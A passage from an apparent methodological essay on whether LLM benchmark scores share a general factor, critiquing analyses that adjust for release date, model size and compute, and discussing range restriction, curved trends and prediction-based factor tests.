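The fall along the largest axis is therefore probably smaller than the reported 14.9 points and clearly below the threshold. This estimate uses rounded loadings and has sampling error, but the adjusted share would have to be much lower than 79 percent to change the conclusion.

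The 24.1-point fall among base models is probably too large as well. The share before adjustment, 90.2 percent, is close to the figure for the largest axis in the main data, but the 66.1 percent after adjustment may again describe a different axis. The bootstrap interval could also be wider because the first factor can point in a different direction in each new sample.

#### A small fall does not mean a small date effect

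Zhu's measure is even less sensitive to release date than PC1's share of total variance. If the benchmarks had only one common factor, that factor would account for all of the common variance before and after adjusting for release date, even if the adjustment removed nine tenths of the factor.

The largest axis's share of common variance can fall only because release date affects the smaller factors less. In Zhu's data, the largest axis has about 9.4 units of common variance and the other axes together have about 1.05. If removing the release-date trend eliminated half of the largest axis's variance and none of the others', its share would fall by about 8 points, to 4.7/5.75, or 82 percent. A 15-point fall would require eliminating about two thirds of the largest axis's variance.

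If release date accounts for 47.7 percent of the variance in PC1 scores, as it does for the rotated factor, the simplified formula implies that removing the date trend eliminates about half of the common variance and lowers PC1's share of total variance from 79 to about 67 percent. The rebuilt common variance gives a similar lower bound of 61 to 72 percent of total variance along one axis, depending on the missing factor correlation.

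Release date therefore seems to account for about half of what the benchmarks share in Zhu's data, compared with about two thirds in Krakauer's. This difference is not surprising, because Krakauer chose major releases over a wide range of dates, whereas Zhu included many configurations of varying strength.

#### Differences between benchmarks after adjustment

Parallel analysis kept one factor after date adjustment, so the economic benchmarks failed to form a separate factor under Zhu's rule. That rule sets a high bar for a second factor, and Zhu also reports an exploratory solution with three factors:

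| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (economic) | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval (economic) | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| τ³-Banking (economic) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench (economic) | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
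| AA-LCR | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| SciCode | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

A loading above 1 is possible here because the factors correlate, which makes the loadings weights rather than correlations.

All four economic benchmarks have their highest loading on factor 1, which Zhu describes as agentic (carrying out tasks in several steps) and realistic work. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and Terminal-Bench Hard both have higher loadings on it than either τ-Bench test. Zhu classed Terminal-Bench Hard as scientific coding, although the original plan had counted it as economic.

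The third factor is almost identical to CritPt, where most scores are near zero, so a few strong models may largely determine it.

The loadings are also imprecise, with bootstrap intervals of 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench and 0.44 to 0.99 for GDPval. Completing tasks and answering academic questions may differ in a way that release date doesn't explain, but these data don't establish a specifically economic ability.

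### Straight lines and curved trends

Both analyses removed straight-line trends, but benchmark scores can't follow a straight line forever. They start near zero or chance, rise as models improve, and level off near the maximum. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, if capability rises steadily with time, each benchmark's score follows an S-shaped curve, and harder benchmarks rise later.

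When the trend is curved, subtracting a line leaves part of the calendar effect in the residuals. Suppose one model comes out each year, and release date completely determines the scores on an easy test and a hard one:

| Year | Easy test | Hard test | Easy residual | Hard residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | −9 | 8 |
| 2 | 75 | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 9 | −9 |
| 4 | 95 | 25 | 3 | −5 |
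| 5 | 95 | 50 | −8 | 9 |

The two tests correlate at 0.65 before adjustment and −0.98 after it. A second easy test with the same scores as the first would have a residual correlation of 1 with it. The residuals reflect only the different shapes of the trends, but a researcher could easily interpret these correlations as evidence of two opposing abilities.

Krakauer's residuals show a milder version of this pattern. GSM8K and HumanEval, both relatively easy for recent models, correlate at 0.90 after adjustment. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which are harder, correlate at 0.86. The lowest correlation, 0.47, is between an easy benchmark and a hard one. Krakauer interprets the two pairs as groups of abilities he calls execution and reasoning, but differently curved trends could have produced some of this grouping.

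Krakauer's own data contain some evidence of curvature. He fitted lines and S-shaped curves to the best score to date on each benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, a curve that levels off at 92 percent fitted much better than a line. For MATH, a line fitted better, and for the other three benchmarks the difference was small. Each comparison used only seven to ten points, so small differences mean little.

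The pace of progress can also change. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A single straight line fitted to models from before and after that date would tend to run too high in the middle and too low at the ends. The benchmarks would share these errors, so some correlation due to release date would remain after the adjustment. This matters more for Krakauer's models, which span the change, than for Zhu's, most of which are probably more recent.

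Zhu's factor scores show less sign of curvature. The S-shaped curve raised R² by only 0.028 over the straight line, and about 0.01 of that would be expected by chance from its two extra parameters. But individual benchmarks could still follow curved trends even if the factor's trend is nearly straight, and Zhu did not repeat the adjustment with curves.

Krakauer could improve the method by converting percentage scores to logits before fitting the lines, since a steady rise in capability then gives a straight trend. Fitting a separate curve to each benchmark could also help, but with five benchmarks and four parameters per curve, Krakauer would have to estimate 20 parameters from 95 scores. A curve flexible enough to follow every change in the trend would also fit individual models' scores, so subtracting it would remove real differences between models.

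### Mixed ages in developmental psychology

Psychologists who study ageing have a similar problem. If they test people aged 30 to 80 on memory and reaction speed, the two abilities correlate across the whole group because both decline with age on average. They would correlate even if the people whose memory declined fastest were no more likely than others to lose speed quickly.

The correlation has two sources, which we can separate with *covariance*, the average product of two scores' distances from their averages:

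$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(x,y\mid a)\big]}_{\text{within each age}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\operatorname{E}[x\mid a],\,\operatorname{E}[y\mid a]\big)}_{\text{between age averages}}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two test scores, $a$ is age, and $\operatorname{E}$ means an average. The first term measures whether people of the same age who do well on one test also do well on the other. The second measures how the two tests' average scores vary together across ages. For models, release date replaces age. Adjusting for date removes the second term to the extent that the fitted line matches the true average scores at each date.

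*Understanding ageing* (Hofer and Sliwinski, 2001) argues that a typical study that tests people of different ages once each does not provide enough evidence that age-related changes depend on each other. *Age is not necessarily aging* (Li and Schmiedek) generally agrees, and shows mathematically that data from mixed-age samples are unsuitable for determining whether they do.

Hofer and Sliwinski suggest reanalysing such studies in groups with a narrow age range. For models, this would mean comparing those released close together. Hofer and Sliwinski consider *longitudinal* studies, which test the same people repeatedly, much stronger evidence about whether changes are correlated.

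The closest equivalent of a longitudinal study for leaderboards would be to follow successive versions in one model family, because a fixed version of a model doesn't change over time. A researcher could then check whether the versions with unusually large gains in coding also made unusually large gains in maths. If so, this would be better evidence that the abilities improve together than a correlation between models from different years, though it could still reflect the developer choosing to work on both at once.

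### Real progress in the date trend

Adjusting for release date can't show whether benchmark scores correlate because one common ability improved steadily or because several unrelated abilities did so at the same time. Both can produce the same scores, so the adjustment would remove the same amount of variance.

Release date therefore predicts roughly two thirds of the common variance in Krakauer's data, but that does not make this variance spurious. His description of the remaining 77 percent as the shared structure without "temporal inflation" is too strong, because the adjustment may have removed some effects of a real common ability and the correlations that survived may have other causes.

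Model size may be one reason benchmark scores still correlate after the release-date trend is removed. Developers often release small models alongside large ones, and the large ones usually do better on most benchmarks. Scores can therefore correlate strongly even among models released on the same day.

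## Controlling for model size and training compute

A model's *scale* is its size, measured by the number of *parameters* (the values it learns in training), or its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Like release date, scale could account for much of the general factor.

The two measures of scale don't always agree. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, estimate training compute with a common rule:

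$$C\approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10²³, although the model is ten times larger.

Scale also correlates with release date. Since the Transformer's introduction in 2017, training compute has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years, according to a chart Kearns made from Epoch AI's data. Models released a year or two apart therefore tend to differ in scale as well as in data and methods. The correlation is imperfect, since models released on the same day can differ greatly in size.

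Separating the effect of scale from that of release date requires knowing each model's scale, which most frontier developers don't publish. Zhu used release date as the main control partly for this reason. Epoch AI's list of notable models supplied training compute for only 58 models, compared with 421 configurations in Zhu's full table. The missing models probably include many of the strongest, since companies that keep their models closed also tend to keep these figures private. Most evidence about scale therefore comes from models with downloadable weights, whose size anyone can check.

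### Early evidence on size

Ilić and Gignac compared their general factor with parameter count across 577 models. The ordinary correlation was 0.54, and the rank correlation was higher, at 0.62, partly because the relation was curved. Factor scores rose sharply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. A linear fit to parameter count explained 29 percent of the variance in the general factor, and a curved fit explained about 6 percentage points more.

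Release date probably explains little of this relation. Ilić and Gignac drew these models from a larger sample in which the middle half, ordered by submission date, joined the leaderboard within 99 days of each other. But submission dates are only a rough guide to release dates, because people can submit new versions of old models.

Ruan and colleagues found a much closer relation by comparing models within the same family, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, leaving out models with instruction training. PC1 accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance. Within each family, PC1 scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. Ruan and colleagues describe the relation as

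$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f$$

- $S_m$ is the position of model $m$ on the component.
- $C_m$ is the model's training compute.
- $\theta_f$ is how quickly family $f$ improves with compute.
- $\nu_f$ is the height of that family's line.

Two model families can reach different levels of performance with the same compute because they differ in training data and methods. Scale therefore accounts for most of the differences within a family, but large differences can remain between families.

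The R² values are less impressive than they seem, because many model families have only three to five sizes. If three models are evenly spaced in log compute and their scores rise with each step, a straight-line fit has an R² of at least 0.75. The stronger evidence is that the pattern recurs in many families, including some trained mainly on code or on several languages.

### Kearns's test on 4,395 models

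Kearns used the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Its models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. He analysed 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because earlier language models had scored below the average person on them. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, reading tables and following objects as people swap them. He dropped 181 models with incomplete results, leaving 4,395.

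Every pair of tasks had a positive rank correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaged 0.64.

#### Subtracting a scaling law

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts performance from scale. For each task, Kearns fitted this curve:

$$\text{expected score}=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ln n-\beta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is the score from random guessing. The curve is halfway between guessing and a perfect score when $\ln n=\beta$, and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. On a task with five answer options, guessing gives 20 percent, so the halfway point is 60 percent. If a model with $\ln n=\beta$ scores 70 percent, its residual is +10 points.

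This method avoids some of the distortion from subtracting straight lines, because the curve can flatten at both ends. Size accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the task.

Kearns then calculated the rank correlations between the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. These averages imply that PC1 accounts for at least 66 percent of the variance in ranks before the adjustment and at least 51 percent after.

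The simplified formula from the date analysis gives a rough estimate of how much of the common variance follows size. If size accounts for the same proportion $q$ of the variance in every task, then

$$0.48=\frac{0.64-q}{1-q},\qquad q\approx0.31$$

Size would then account for 0.31/0.64, or about 48 percent, of what the tasks have in common. The formula also predicts that size would account for 47 percent of the variance in PC1 scores. In Kearns's factor analysis, size accounted for 47.4 percent of the variance in the dominant factor, close to this estimate.

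About half of the general dimension in Kearns's data therefore follows model size, similar to the share that follows release date in Zhu's data. The two shares may overlap, because Kearns didn't adjust for date. Many of his 4,395 rows are also variants of the same models, so they are far from independent.

#### The structured model

Kearns's factor analysis of the raw scores extracted five factors. The first had 72 percent of the common variance and the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. The second had 16 percent and also followed size, with an R² of 0.419. Kearns suspected that the first factor was a stand-in for size, and he built a *structured capabilities model* that includes size explicitly:

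$$\mathbf{z}=\Lambda\mathbf{f}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},\qquad \mathbf{f}=\mathbf{w}\ln n+\mathbf{u}$$

The first equation is the ordinary common-factor model. In the second, a language model's position on each factor depends partly on its size, through the weights $\mathbf{w}$, and partly on other differences, $\mathbf{u}$. Kearns also transformed the scores with the inverse of the scaling curve, which stretches differences near chance level and near a perfect score.

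The structured model has three main factors:

| Share of common variance | Tasks with high loadings | R² with size |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Counting objects, reading tables, interpreting dates | 0.379 |
| 36% | Recognising sarcasm, judging causes, finding funny misspellings | 0.554 |
| 14% | Following a sequence of events or swapped objects | 0.416 |

The first factor starts to rise at the smallest model sizes, and the third starts to rise at the largest. Kearns interprets the factors as abilities that emerge one after another as models grow.

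He argues that including size shows the single dominant factor to be illusory, but the three shares were almost the same with transformed scores and no size term. This is because the structured model's equations use size to predict the factors rather than subtracting it from the scores, so the factors still contain all the variance related to size.

The general dimension remained after the transformation. For scores above the guessing rate, the transformation keeps the models in the same order on each task, so the rank correlations don't change. An average rank correlation of 0.64 still implies that one axis accounts for about two thirds of the variance in ranks. Kearns let his factors correlate, so that axis can be spread over all three.

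Adding the size term improved the model's BIC by about 3,260 points, even after the penalty for its five extra parameters. This shows that size helps predict the scores, but other measures of fit were slightly better without the term.

Another of Kearns's experiments is evidence that the factor is not only a stand-in for size. He left out each task in turn and predicted its scores in three ways: from the structured model's factors, from principal components of the other tasks, and from size alone. He fitted each prediction to the lowest 80 percent of scores and tested it on the highest 20 percent. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.16 for the factors, 1.47 for the principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

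Size alone was the worst predictor on all 19 tasks. The factors and the components had an advantage because they used five predictors instead of one, but a difference this consistent suggests that scores on other tasks carry a lot of information that size does not. The factors and the components did not differ statistically significantly from each other (p = 0.64).

### How stable the relation with size is

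Hardy and colleagues analysed over 4,000 models on the same leaderboard, using all six of its benchmarks. They scored each model on one general factor and six smaller factors, one for each benchmark. They then estimated how each factor changes with the logarithm of parameter count, controlling for the type of training and for differences between the people and organisations who submitted the models.

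They measured the stability of each estimate with a reliability index:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\tau^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average slope and $\tau^2$ is how much the slope varies. The index is close to 1 if the slope is nearly constant and 0.5 if it varies by about as much as its average value. These are the results:

| Factor | Change with ten times as many parameters | Reliability |
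|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Model size affects benchmark scores mostly through the general factor. Only the knowledge benchmark gains much more from size than that factor explains, perhaps because a larger model can store more facts. BIG-Bench Hard gains nothing extra, which agrees with Kearns's finding that much of the shared variation in scores across its tasks follows model size.

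The reliability of the slope was only 0.53 for raw benchmark scores, compared with 0.97 for the general factor, although Hardy and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly exchangeable. About 30 percent of the variation in the raw-score slopes came from differences between benchmarks, a source of variation that a single factor can't have.

Hardy and colleagues interpret the 0.97 as stability across contributors, but they define $\tau^2$ as the variation across repeated samples of benchmark questions. The figure therefore mainly shows that the slope hardly depends on which questions the analyst uses. It doesn't mean that size accounts for 97 percent of the general factor.

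Their results also show that parameter count is a flawed measure of scale. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. At the same parameter count, these models scored 0.84 units lower on the general factor than other models, almost as large a drop as from a tenfold reduction in size. An analysis that controls only for parameter count would treat this gap as unrelated to scale.

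### Zhu's 58 models with known compute

Separating the effects of size and release date requires including both in the same analysis. Zhu tried this for the 58 models with known training compute. Adjusting for release date alone lowered the first factor's share of common variance by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and the logarithm of compute lowered it by only 9.3 points.

Zhu concludes that compute adds little beyond date, and suggests that the two predictors split their shared variance because later models are also larger. But this can't explain why the share fell by less. When two predictors overlap, a regression divides the credit between them, so each may get a smaller coefficient. The total variance they remove doesn't shrink:

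$$R^2_{\text{date and compute}}=R^2_{\text{date}}+(1-R^2_{\text{date}})\,\rho^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a benchmark and compute with date held constant. Its square can't be negative, so controlling for both date and compute removes at least as much variance from every benchmark as controlling for date alone. The same is true of any weighted sum of the benchmarks, including PC1.

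#### Why the share can fall by less

One possible explanation is that the share is a ratio. Suppose that the largest axis has 9 units of common variance and the other axes together have 1. The adjustments could then have these effects:

| Adjustment | Largest axis | Other axes | Largest axis's share | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 90% | – |
| Date | 4 | 1 | 80% | 10 points |
| Date and compute | 3 | 0.5 | 86% | 4 points |

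Adding compute as a control removes another unit of variance from the largest axis and halves the variance of the others. The largest axis loses more variance in total than it does without this control, but its share falls by less. Zhu also standardises the residuals again before the factor analysis, which can change the ratio further if some benchmarks lose more variance than others.

A change in the first factor's orientation when compute enters the regression could also produce the difference. In the main data, this problem appears to have lowered the reported share by about 15 points, roughly twice the 7.2-point difference between the two drops here.

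Chance is a third possibility. The 95 percent interval for the fall among the 96 main configurations was 38 points wide, and estimates from 58 models would normally be less precise. The two falls come from the same models, so some of their errors should cancel in the difference between them, but Zhu gives no interval for that difference or for either fall.

The published figures can't show which explanation is right. They also don't support Zhu's suggestion that release date has replaced scale as the variable to control for. Compute could explain a substantial part of the general dimension that date doesn't explain, and still produce a smaller fall in the share.

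#### A more direct comparison

Regressing the PC1 scores on date, on compute, and on both would be more informative and would measure the overlap that Zhu proposes. For example, if the three R² values were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 (invented numbers), compute would add 0.10 to the R² from date alone, and date would add 0.20 to the R² from compute alone. Either predictor could account for the remaining 0.30 of the 0.60.

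Even a good measure of training compute would miss some differences in scale. A model's reasoning settings all have the same training compute, but some use much more computation per question. Zhu planned to treat reasoning effort as a second measure of scale but did not run that check.

### Scale as a route to improvement

Later models improve partly through scale, so controlling for it changes the question to how much they improve for other reasons. Suppose a 2024 model scores 40 on a benchmark and its 2026 successor, trained with ten times as much compute, scores 70. If the extra compute alone would have added 20 points, better data and methods added the other 10.

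A trend on release date includes all 30 points. Holding compute constant leaves only the 10 points from better data and methods. In Ruan and colleagues' equation, the 20 points from added compute come from moving along one family's line, and the other 10 come from moving to a higher line.

The smaller figure is useful to a developer with a fixed training budget who wants to know how much improved methods would help. It would understate the progress users have seen, because they also benefit from the extra compute. Adjusting the scores for both date and compute makes it possible to test whether models that do better than expected for their age and scale on one benchmark also do so on others.

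Subtracting the effect of size, like adjusting for release date, removes the same variance whether larger models gain one broad ability or many separate skills. This matters for Kearns's view that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size. Kearns says that his model doesn't establish causes.

The Open LLM Leaderboard could help measure how much the effects of size and date overlap, because it lists the sizes and publication dates of thousands of models. It includes no closed frontier models, so the answer might not apply to them.

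## Comparing models released close together

An analyst can also control for release date without a regression by including only models released within a few months of each other. Hofer and Sliwinski suggest the same remedy for studies of ageing.

This method makes no assumption about the shape of the trend, because scores have little time to rise over a few months. Subtracting a straight line can leave part of a curved trend in the residuals. In the earlier example of scores that rise by 20 points a year, release date accounts for 13 percent of the variance among models released over one year, but only about 4 percent among models released over six months.

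The main drawback of comparing only models released close together is that few models remain. A short window also usually contains a narrower range of ability than the full table, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks. The method doesn't control for scale either, because developers release small and large models at the same time.

### How a narrower range shrinks the factor

Psychologists call this problem *range restriction*. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* gives the example of college students, who may differ less in intelligence than the whole population does. Intelligence may therefore predict their success at work poorly even if it matters a lot in general.

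We can calculate the effect on a general factor. Suppose that each of twelve benchmarks has a variance of 1, of which 0.79 is common and 0.21 is specific to that benchmark. Every pair then correlates at 0.79, and PC1 accounts for 81 percent of the total variance. Now take a window in which the models' standard deviation on the general dimension is only half as large. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the common part falls to a quarter, or 0.1975, while the specific part stays at 0.21. With $k$ as the ratio of the new spread to the old, the correlation becomes

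$$r'=\frac{k^2r}{k^2r+(1-r)}=\frac{0.1975}{0.1975+0.21}=0.485$$

PC1's share falls to (1 + 11 × 0.485)/12, or 53 percent. The factor looks much weaker, even though the benchmarks still measure the same abilities in the same way.

Real specialisation could produce the same correlations. The last row below describes models that vary in general ability as much as the full set does but have much more uneven strengths. The standard deviations assume a value of 15 points for the full table.

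| Models | Common variance | Specific variance | Correlation | PC1's share | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 81% | 15 points |
| Window with half the general spread | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 53% | 10 points |
| Window with specialised models | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 53% | 19 points |

The spread of the raw scores shrinks in one case and grows in the other, but standardising the scores separately within each window removes this difference. A test for specialisation should therefore compare the variances before standardising, preferably on a logit scale, because raw scores also bunch together near 100 percent.

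Psychologists often correct correlations for range restriction. Hunter, Schmidt and Le provide corrections for both direct restriction, where an institution selects people on the test itself, and indirect restriction, where it selects them on something correlated with the test. A release window restricts range indirectly, because it selects models by date. In the example above, solving the formula for $r$ recovers the original 0.79 from the restricted 0.485. But this works only if the specific variance is the same inside and outside the window, which an analyst testing for specialisation can't assume.

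### Benchmarks that cover different periods

A single table of correlations can mix benchmarks that cover long and short ranges of model release dates. In Epoch AI's data, METR Time Horizons, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, includes models from 2019 to 2025. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, includes only models released since December 2024.

Each correlation uses only models scored on both benchmarks. METR Time Horizons can have a high correlation with another benchmark that goes back to 2019, but any correlation with Fiction.liveBench comes from recent models alone. A lower correlation with Fiction.liveBench could therefore reflect the shorter period rather than anything unusual about understanding stories. Epoch AI also warns that a wide date range can produce high correlations for METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath even though current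 models do differ on them.

Recalculating every correlation using only models from the same period would make the comparison fairer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) did something similar, splitting 53 models into those released before and after October 2024 and recalculating its main results for each half. A result that holds in both halves can't come only from differences between the earlier and later models, though release dates still vary within each half.

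### Four periods

Krakauer divided his models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | PC1's share | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
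| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

He concludes that the general factor rose and then fell. In his account, it peaked while every developer was training larger models in much the same way, then weakened as they specialised, for example in coding, tool use or long chains of reasoning.

The last column corrects the scaling error in his formulas, which is easiest to see in the last period. PC1 accounts for 64 percent of a total of 4, so its eigenvalue is 2.56. Adding the published second eigenvalue of 1.88 gives 4.44, but the eigenvalues for four benchmarks can't add up to more than 4. With the corrected value of 1.41, the sum is 3.97. Krakauer's appendix supports the correction by giving the corrected values for the two middle periods, 0.24 and 0.42. The error doesn't affect PC1's percentages because it multiplies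 every eigenvalue by the same factor.

#### The first and last periods

The percentages for the first and last periods mean little, because PC1 explains a large share of the variance in any table with so few rows. By a rough calculation, random scores on four benchmarks would typically give PC1 about 72 percent of the variance with three models and about 60 percent with four. The published figures of 79 and 64 percent are only slightly higher. The first period also lasts four years, which is not a narrow window.

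There is therefore no good evidence that the factor rose from 79 to 92 percent, or that it later fell to 64.

#### The two middle periods

The second and third periods contain a general factor. PC1 explained 92 percent of the variance in the second period and 80 percent in the third. For comparison, Krakauer shuffled each column of scores 10,000 times to remove any real correlation. For each period, only 5 percent of the shuffled tables gave PC1 a share above 61 percent (second period) or 64 percent (third period). The third period lasts about six months, so release date is unlikely to have produced most of the correlation in it, although differences in model size could have.

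The drop between these two periods is the best evidence for the second half of his claim. When he adds GPQA Diamond and uses seven models in each period, the drop is slightly larger, from 92 to 77 percent. But the samples are too small to rule out chance. If one pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among seven, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40 percent of the time. Averaging six pairs makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but all six depend on the same few models.

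Krakauer argues that release date can't explain the fall, because there is almost no trend within six months. However, the second period lasts 13 months. On his fitted line, MATH scores rise by 34 points a year, or about 37 points over the second period and 17 over the third.

The second period also includes both Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4, which are 58 points apart on his 100-point scale. A range that wide would produce high correlations by itself. If the spread on the general dimension were 45 percent smaller in the third period, the average correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.73 even if models had not specialised. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the periods, which left less room for strong models to differ.

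PC1's share in the third period, 77 percent, matches its share among all 19 models after adjusting for release date. Krakauer takes the match as evidence that the field as a whole has become less uniform. But the 19 models include the seven from the second period, so the adjusted figure can't describe only the later field. If PC1's share is roughly 77 percent without a date trend, then the earlier 92 percent is the unusual figure, and the wide range of models in that period could explain it.

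A real decline among stronger models might have a parallel in people. Spearman proposed in 1927 that mental tests correlate less strongly among people with high general ability. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, a meta-analysis found this tendency overall, but only a little more than half of its studies directly confirmed it. The effect seems weak and hard to detect even in studies of people, so seven or eight models per period are far too few to test for it.

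### Adding models in order of release

Krakauer also used an *expanding window*, starting with the earliest models, adding the others in order of release, and repeating the component analysis after each addition. On the four benchmarks, PC1's share stayed above 90 percent. It peaked at 95.5 percent in early 2024, around the release of Claude 3 Opus, and ended at 93.3 percent.

The expanding-window results differ from those for separate periods because an expanding window never drops the early, weak models. Those models keep the range of scores wide, so PC1 stays large even if the newest models differ in more varied ways. Krakauer makes this point and bases his claim of a decline on the separate periods. But the separate periods have the opposite problem, since a narrow range of scores can make a factor look weaker when nothing else has changed.

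Krakauer reports a statistically significant change in PC1's share in early 2024 (p = 0.004), based on a test that shuffled the sequence of shares. Consecutive windows have all but one model in common, so their shares change gradually even if the structure of abilities stays the same. Shuffling removes that smoothness, which makes the real sequence look more unusual than it is. He acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a gradual trend from a structural change.

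The direction of PC1 hardly changed either. On four benchmarks, no new model rotated it by more than 0.57 degrees. On five benchmarks, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer calls this his most consequential result and interprets it as a change in what general intelligence means for these models. But after a 6.4-degree rotation, the old and new weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical directions. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set rotates PC1 by almost as much, 5.6 degrees, so the change mostly reflects one unusual model.

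### Choosing between current models

A buyer usually chooses among models available at the same time, so the relevant correlations are among models released within a narrow window. Such models span a narrow range of scores, which complicates claims about specialisation, but the buyer faces that same range, so the correlations need no correction for it. Zhu makes the same point about contemporary models but doesn't analyse a single window. The data would allow this, at least for the nine benchmarks with scores for 409 configurations. A six-month window would probably contain more than a hundred of these configurations, though many would be different settings of the same model.

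Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, estimate more directly how much an overall ranking helps. They used Artificial Analysis data from 18 November 2026 on nine benchmarks and 30 models, 19 of which had come out since the start of October. They left out one benchmark at a time, ranked the recent models on the other eight, and selected pairs from the upper half that were no more than three places apart. The other eight scores correctly predicted which model would do better on the ninth in about 71 percent of 209 comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions from only four benchmarks were correct 69 percent of the time.

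The median difference on the omitted benchmark was 6.5 percentage points, which could matter to a buyer. An overall index is useful for making a shortlist, but a buyer who mainly needs coding should then compare the shortlisted models' coding scores.

Small differences on an individual benchmark can also be due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far sampling error could change each model's rank on SWE-bench Verified, and placed 13 of 173 models in the leading tier. Differences are especially unreliable near the maximum score. Lin and Lin repeatedly divided models' saved answers to competition maths problems into two halves. In 32 cases, two models both scored at least 95 percent in the first half and differed by one correct answer out of 180. Their order reversed in the second half in 8 of those cases.

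## Testing the single factor by prediction

Parallel analysis kept one factor in Zhu's data, both before and after date adjustment, but one number per model may not be enough, because parallel analysis can miss a small second dimension that carries useful information. A more direct test is to hide some scores, predict them from one number per model and then from several, and compare the errors.

The earlier example with two coding tests and two maths tests shows how the two approaches can disagree. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.80 and tests of different subjects at 0.48, which gives eigenvalues of 2.76, 0.84, 0.20 and 0.20. The Kaiser rule keeps only one factor because the second eigenvalue is below 1. Parallel analysis also keeps only one, however many models there are, because its cutoff for the second eigenvalue stays above 1.

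Suppose we hide the scores on one coding test. The average of the other three tests explains 48 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. A regression that can give the remaining coding test more weight than the maths tests explains 65 percent. The second dimension therefore improves the prediction, although both rules discard it.

Testing predictions also helps avoid keeping too many factors. Adding a factor never worsens the best fit to the scores used to estimate it, but a factor that reflects only noise tends to worsen predictions of hidden scores.

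### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Zhu ran this kind of test on the 96 configurations with all twelve scores. The main targets were the four benchmarks of paid or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. For GDPval, the steps are:

1. Remove the GDPval column, which leaves eleven benchmarks.
2. Divide the configurations into five groups and set one aside.
3. Using only the other four groups (about 77 configurations), standardise the scores, extract three factors, and calculate the weights that turn a model's eleven scores into its positions on the factors.
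4. In the same four groups, fit a regression that predicts GDPval scores from the factor positions.
5. Apply the weights and the regression to the group set aside, and compare the predictions with the actual GDPval scores.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with each of the other groups set aside.

The procedure then repeats with another benchmark as the target. Refitting the factors in step 3 is important because if Zhu had extracted them from all 96 configurations, the test models' scores would have influenced the weights used to predict those same models.

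Zhu compared the three factors with several simpler predictors. One was the *mean index*, a plain average of the eleven standardised scores. These are the average results for the four work benchmarks:

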